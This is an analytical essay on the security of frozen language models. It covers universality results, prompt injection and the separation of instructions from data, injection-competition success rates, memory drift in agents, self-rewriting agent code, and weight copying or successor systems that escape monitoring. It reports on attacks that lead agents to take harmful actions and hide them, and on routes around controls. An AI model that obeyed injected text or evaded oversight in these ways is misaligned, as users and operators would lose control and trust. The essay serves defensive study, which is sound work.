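Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights. For example, when the simulated machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and goes to state B.

Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory that stored the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. Each step worked as follows:

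1. A simple program fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol under the head.
2. The model produced a line of text that gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The program read that line and updated the memory.

The 15 states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, which leaves 29. The model gave the right output in all 29. The model could not have been universal without the external memory, because a model that accepts only a limited length of text can distinguish only a finite number of situations.

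The program that handled the memory did some of the computation, which weakened the claim about the model, so Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed that program in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They used a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system matches the first few symbols to a rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, the rule "a b gives c" turns the string a b a into b a c.

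They translated the same universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, then put all the rules in a single system prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001. They checked every rule, and the model applied each one correctly.

The experiment generated text in an unusual way. At each step, the model received only the system prompt and two symbols from the string, and it always chose the most probable token. Its output went to the far end of the string, which could be much longer than the model's context. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, so the string can grow. Without them, the system would have a fixed amount of memory and would not be universal.

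These results show that fixed weights do not restrict a system to a fixed set of programs. If such a system had unlimited memory, no general method could predict what it does on every input, because the halting problem is undecidable. Real systems have limited memory, so that result does not apply to them, but they still have too many possible inputs for anyone to check.

Universality says little about practical behaviour, however. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated head one place to the right usually takes

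n(n − 1)² + 3n

calls to the model. For 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls for a single step of a very simple machine. The earlier simulation was also brittle. Schuurmans had to design the prompts carefully, could not get every model to work, and found that Flan-U-PaLM did not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

Universality does not require a capable model either. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a table predicting each symbol from the previous three could simulate any Turing machine under the same decoding method. They conjecture that almost any language model with random weights is already universal, and that training mainly makes its behaviour understandable to people.

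A frozen model that can compute anything by simulating a computer still outputs only text, and the agent code determines whether that text can send an email or delete a file. The more pressing concern for an operator is whether someone else's text can easily redirect a model that can take such actions.

### Adversarial reprogramming

Researchers were redirecting fixed networks before chatbots became common. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues took image classifiers and made them perform tasks their developers had not intended. The attacker trained a pattern to add to each input image and decided what the classifier's usual labels would mean in the new task. If F is the fixed classifier, the new system is

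new answer = h_out(F(h_in(new input))),

where h_in prepares the input and h_out translates the label. The classifier's weights stay the same, and the attacker's program is in the two outer functions.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to networks that classify text. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes later work that used image classifiers to sort DNA sequences and judge the sentiment of sentences. Researchers still largely didn't know why the method worked, and it usually failed on untrained networks. So training seems to make networks much easier to redirect in practice, although random networks might be universal in theory.

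Switching an image classifier to a new task through its input was an attack that required a specially trained pattern. Chatbot users do this routinely with a written request, because developers train today's language models to take on new tasks that way.

### Instructions and data in the same sequence

An email assistant receives its instructions from its developer and its user. The emails are data, which the assistant should summarise but not obey. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens, and the word "send" enters the network as the same list of numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that developers mark the difference with delimiters and role labels, but these do not create a hard security boundary.

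Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give an example that involves no attacker. They told the model Phi-3 to summarise some emails and ignore any requests in them. One email, a friendly message about a team event, included a request for a confirmation email. Phi-3 issued a command to send one.

To measure the problem, the researchers treat a model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s and data d. They add a short extra request x, called a probe, to one or the other and compare the results:

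separation = average of Δ(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

where Δ is a measure of how much two sets of outputs differ. A model that ignores the difference between instructions and data behaves the same way in both cases and scores zero.

In practice, the probes have one-word answers. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The score is the percentage of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instruction.

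On 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent with no special precautions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes worse. The researchers then tried three remedies and also recorded utility, the percentage of probes a model answered when they were real instructions. The averages for the seven models with public weights were:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
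|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Better-worded prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Computer-optimised prompts | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly solved the problem but made the models worse at following real instructions. GPT-4 was an exception, since better prompts raised both its utility and its separation, which rose from 20.8 to 95.3 percent. But GPT-4 had helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage. All of these models are old, so the scores are better evidence of the cause of the problem than of its present size.

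Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) later changed the network itself in *ASIDE*. Their method rotates the numbers that represent each data token by 90 degrees, so a pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged, so the network can tell the two kinds apart from its first layer. The surrounding software has to know which text is data.

Separation was between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than in ordinary models with the same training. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on one benchmark and from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on another. The rotation resembles a no-execute bit because it marks which parts of the input should not act as instructions. However, a processor does not run a page with that bit set, while a network only learns from training to treat rotated tokens differently and sometimes fails to do so.

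Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can make an ordinary model perfectly safe from prompt injection. Their proof covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no enforced barrier between them, and use the result to make decisions such as whether to call a tool. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell from the network's internal numbers whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

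(1 − T)/2,

where T measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the network. T is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At T = 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5 percent of the time.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of perfection. It does not establish how often attacks succeed, and T could be very close to 1. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the two kinds of text overlap in the deeper layers of a network. They exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

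*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect an agent even if it separates instructions from data perfectly and never follows an outsider's instructions. For example, an assistant that correctly treats an invoice as data may still send money to a fraudulent account listed on it. Data-oriented attacks on ordinary programs likewise work without an illegal jump.

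### How often injected instructions succeed

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition they ran with AI companies and government institutes. Participants tried to plant instructions in material an agent would process, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and leave any sign of that action out of its final reply to the user.

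The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound on how often single-turn attacks would succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often would not have these advantages. The study did not cover attackers who adapt over several turns.

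A low rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.005 and n = 200, this is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the number of successes in the competition kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

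*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks and recorded 41,824 attempted attacks. A substantial fraction succeeded, the models rarely refused openly, and greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. Filters designed for chatbots worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. Adding stronger warnings to the model's own instructions was the most effective single defence, although it affected some models' ordinary work more than others'.

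### Comparison with return-oriented programming

Prompt injection and return-oriented programming both use attacker-chosen data to produce new behaviour from fixed weights or code. The approved weights or code would still pass a signature check afterwards. The mechanisms are otherwise quite different.

| | Return-oriented programming | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The program's instructions | The weights and inference code |
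| What the attacker supplies | Addresses and numbers on the stack | Text or other input in the context |
| How it gets in | Through a memory flaw | Through the ordinary input |
| Building blocks | Gadgets with exact effects | No separate units that an attacker can list |
| Result | The same each time, if memory is laid out as expected | More or less probable |
| What the program is doing | Running in an order its developers never intended | Running as its developers intended |

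The two fields use similar proofs of universality. Tegge and colleagues checked their gadgets against a list of required operations, and Schuurmans and colleagues checked a model against the rules of a universal system. Schuurmans's first design also resembles jump-oriented programming, a variant of code reuse in which a dispatcher gadget starts each of the other gadgets in turn. The program that fetched the prompts served as the dispatcher.

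Roemer and colleagues argued that good code does not ensure good computation. For a similar reason, a model with fixed weights can still behave badly. Locking the model can also preserve a weakness, because wording that reliably misdirects it will keep working until somebody changes the model or the software around it. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so one discovery may affect many systems.

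Developers cannot fix prompt injection the way they fix a buffer overflow. A programmer can add a length check without losing anything the program was meant to do, but a model that ignored its context could not answer questions or summarise documents. Control-flow integrity has no direct equivalent either. It relies on a list of the destinations each jump may reach, and nobody can write a similar list of the acceptable responses to every possible text.

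The comparison with code reuse can also make prompt injection look more powerful than it is. A gadget runs whenever the processor reaches it, whatever the purpose of the attack, but developers can train a model to resist instructions from outsiders. The gap between 0.5 and 8.5 percent suggests that some models resist much better than others. An attacker who injects text usually can't choose the model's exact output, which makes a long chain of steps harder to control. If each of ten steps independently has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, the whole chain works only about 35 percent of the time.

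The two attacks also differ in where a reliable defence can be placed. A return-oriented attack runs with all the permissions of the program it takes over, so W^X and its successors have to operate inside that program or beneath it. But a model's output has no effect on a mailbox until the agent code acts on it. If the agent code gives an email assistant no way to send messages while it is summarising, a planted request to send one will fail however the model responds. This protection works only while the agent code stays as its developers wrote it.

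## Memory, agent code and successor models

An agent can also change in ways that outlast a single request. It can save notes to read in later sessions and, if its permissions allow, edit its own agent code. Neither change alters the weights.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-running agent into five layers and gives each a score for how hard it is to govern.

| Layer | What it contains | Score |
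|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The weights from the model's first, general training | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Later training that shapes refusals and other default behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Files that describe the agent's role and character | 0.02 |
| Memory | Records saved from earlier sessions | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | Further training or adapters that depend on the agent's own behaviour | 0.90 |

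A lock on the weights prevents changes to the first two layers and rules out the fifth, provided the lock also covers adapters. The agent code stores the self-narrative and the memory as text and later puts them into the context, so both can change while the weights stay locked.

Tallam calculates each score as

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one. Each runs from 0 to 1. For memory, the calculation is

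0.7 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.35)/(0.55 + 0.05) = 0.61.

Tallam chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. An operator who kept daily copies of an agent's memory might set r at 0.95, which would cut the score to about 0.05. The self-narrative changes most often in this scheme but scores lowest, because a person can read the file, compare it with an earlier version and restore that version.

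### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

Tallam tested whether restoring that file also restores the agent's behaviour. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description instructed it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while an edited version called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. To build up memory under the edited version, Tallam gave the agent a series of messages from a user who wanted fast, confident advice, and the agent decided which exchanges to save.

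There were four conditions:

- **Control:** the original self-description and no saved memory.
- **Edit only:** the edited self-description and no saved memory.
- **Edit and memory:** the edited self-description and the memory saved under it.
- **Reverted:** the original self-description again, with the saved memory kept.

In each condition, the agent gave advice on five tasks where acting hastily could cause harm: a security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vendor contract with a vague clause, and a barely tested software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

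| Condition | Edited style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edited self-description raised the first score from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original brought it down only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that survived was

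(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

or about 68 percent. The same calculation gives 65 percent for bias towards action and 94 percent for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

This is one small study of a single model family, with a model as the judge, and Tallam calls it preliminary. Changing the score of one of the reverted agent's five answers by a point would have moved the 68 percent by four percentage points.

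The cause of the shift is also uncertain. One of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. An agent that had kept the careful self-description throughout might also have saved and followed that request. Tallam did not test that case, so the reverted agent may have been respecting the user's wishes. The operator has much the same problem either way, because the visible instructions were back to normal but the behaviour was not.

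Deleting the saved memory as well would have returned this agent to the control condition. In a real deployment, doing so would also delete everything useful the agent had learned about its users and their projects. An operator with dated copies of the memory could restore an earlier one, but would need to know when the unwanted change began. Restarting the server from clean weights would not help, since saved memory is meant to survive a restart, as the voting machine's battery-backed memory did.

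Tallam expects most trouble to come from many small updates that each look reasonable. A reviewer who checks them one at a time could miss their combined effect, so Tallam recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded baseline at least as often as its memory changes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's memory changes what it reads, and its code determines which tools it has and how it uses the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote its own agent code while the model stayed frozen. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the researchers tested each change on programming tasks instead.

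1. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
2. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent, and the earlier version stays in the archive.
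4. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, for solving the Polyglot tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini. The rise is informative because the weights stayed the same throughout, although current models score far higher on SWE-bench.

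The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The rewritten code let the agents view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace an exact piece of text, and attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best solution. Most of the benefit did not depend on the original model. When the researchers ran the rewritten code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems tested, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting code.

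Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and the agents could not alter the host machine. The agents could modify only their own Python code. They could not change the program that managed the archive and chose which agents to modify. The archive recorded every change, and the researchers monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour. For future systems, the researchers suggest exploring a permanently unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

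Work in 2026 has made more of the system editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that generates their modifications. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent rewrites all the source code that runs it, including its system prompt and tools. The model stays frozen, as does an interface that calls it, executes commands and records each run. *SIA* (2026) updates the weights as well as the agent code. Locked weights would block the weight updates in *SIA* but not the code changes in any of these systems.

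Some agents change while working on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools as it tries to fix a software problem. An operator who inspected its code only before and after each task could miss tools it used in between.

### How far a frozen model limits the system

Rules on AI self-improvement often depend on whether developers have retrained the model. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that checking for retraining is not enough for coding agents. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the agent code to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

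Suppose V₀ is the quality of the system's work at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η₁, η₂, … are the gains from successive rewrites of the agent code. Let V* be the best result that any agent code could achieve with the frozen weights. Then

V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … ≤ V*.

The gains must eventually shrink towards zero, but the system may change a great deal before then. If V₀ is 0.2 and V* is 0.5, the system can become two and a half times as good while every check shows that the weights are unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that current safety frameworks test models with good agent code but schedule new tests around training. A rewrite of the agent code between two tests can therefore go unexamined.

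Their argument assumes that such a ceiling exists and that rewriting agent code can widen the range of things a frozen model can do. They propose an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds capabilities to the agent code one at a time, but they have not run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is suggestive evidence for the second assumption, but it is not conclusive because some of its improvements, such as making several attempts, may only have made better use of abilities the model already had.

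Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 real software development sessions and found that code changes became steadily smaller from one saved revision to the next. This decline could mean agents were reaching a limit, but programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern.

### What write protection would prevent

W^X would not have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine from modifying its own code, which is written in Python and runs through an interpreter. Sealing the running program's memory would not have helped either, because the agents edited files and the system then ran the new version separately.

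Making the code files read-only would prevent an agent from changing itself in place. But the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps each old agent and creates a new one beside it, so an operator would also need to control which agent code can run, for example by allowing only code signed by the developer. This is harder to enforce for a coding agent, whose normal work includes writing and running programs. One of those programs could be another agent, if it had a way to call a model. The operator could let ordinary scripts run but keep the credentials for calling models where those scripts can't reach them.

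With full protection, the system would have stayed at 20 percent on SWE-bench until people improved its code. The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could get better at solving tasks but never modified one another. That version's gains tapered off quickly, which gives a rough idea of what an operator would lose by protecting only the part that makes modifications.

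People can do some of this work. The best agent the system found on SWE-bench was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's maintainers. An operator could therefore keep the agent code read-only, let the agent propose changes, and have a person review them before release. That would keep much of the benefit, but the agent would improve only as fast as people could review its changes.

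### Copies and newly built systems

A lock protects one installation. If w₁(t) is the set of weights on the locked machine at time t, and w₂(t) is the set on another machine, the lock guarantees that

w₁(t) = w₀

for every t after loading. It places no condition on w₂(t).

People in online forums often argue that unchangeable code would do little to stop an AI system from improving itself. A system that could read its own code from read-only memory could copy it to ordinary memory, edit the copy and run it on different hardware. Even without access to its own code, a system could build a new one with the same goals. People who worry about runaway self-improvement fear a sequence of systems that each build a more capable one, and no system in that sequence would need to alter itself.

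The argument is correct about what a lock covers. But copying, training and deployment each require some kind of access, and an operator can deny each kind separately.

- **Copying** requires permission to read the weights and a way to send them out. The inference code has to read the weights, but the model's tools do not. The size of the weights also helps. Sending the 26 gigabytes of a 13-billion-weight model would take about seven hours at one megabyte per second and 30 days at ten kilobytes per second. The largest models would take much longer.
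- **Training** requires GPUs, data and permission to start a job. A small edit to a copied model may need little of this, but building a capable new model needs a great deal.
- **Deployment** requires machines on which the new system can keep running, along with credentials for any tools and accounts it is to use. An operator can require a person's approval before granting these.

Even an unedited copy could be dangerous. It would have no new abilities, but the original operator could not monitor it or shut it down.

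These controls suit a system whose work needs none of this access, such as an assistant that answers customers' questions. They are harder to maintain for a system that helps develop AI, because that work requires some of this access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Without that access, the work would have taken a person two to three days.

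The people who control access can also make mistakes, or the system might persuade them to grant more than they should. Companies have commercial reasons to grant broad access, since they want the next model to be better.

### Who writes the next version

AI developers already use their models to write much of the software used to build later versions. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put its share at 75 percent in April, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code.

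These percentages measure the quantity of code across many kinds of software, so they do not show how much training or inference code comes from AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code. But on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

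OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents can therefore do much of the research without the authority to release the result. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic said Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work the company measured.

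About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Anthropic can therefore refuse individual actions, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the screening missed.

How much protection approval provides depends on the quality of the review. Anthropic warns that human review will become a bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company already uses an automated Claude reviewer to examine proposed changes, and it estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Such a reviewer can catch ordinary mistakes, but it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. If a harmful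 change passes review, it reaches the next version through the authorised update path, however well the company locked the current one.

### What each kind of protection covers

Read-only storage could protect more of an AI system than W^X does, but some parts have to change for the system to be useful.

| Part that can change | Does W^X cover it? | Could read-only storage cover it? | What would be lost |
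|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code on the CPU | Yes, but the program may be able to change permissions unless its pages are sealed | Yes, once start-up is complete | Repairs to a running server |
| GPU routines | No, on the GPUs that researchers tested | Yes, once compiling is complete | New routines compiled during use |
| Weights | No, because they are data | Yes | Learning during use and quick corrections |
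| Adapters | No | Yes | Quick changes for new tasks or customers |
| Agent code | Not if it is in an interpreted language such as Python | Yes, with a limit on which other agent code can run | Self-improvement and new tools written during a task |
| Self-description and standing instructions | No | Yes | Adjustments by the user or the agent |
| Saved memory | No | Only by freezing it at a chosen date | Anything the agent would have learned afterwards |
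| Context and key-value cache | No | No | The ability to take requests and generate text |
| Files and scripts that the agent writes | No, except for machine code while it is in memory | Only where the agent does not need to write | Coding, editing and similar work |
| Copies and successors on other machines | No | No, because the lock is on a different machine | Nothing from the lock itself, but denying access would reduce AI's help with research |
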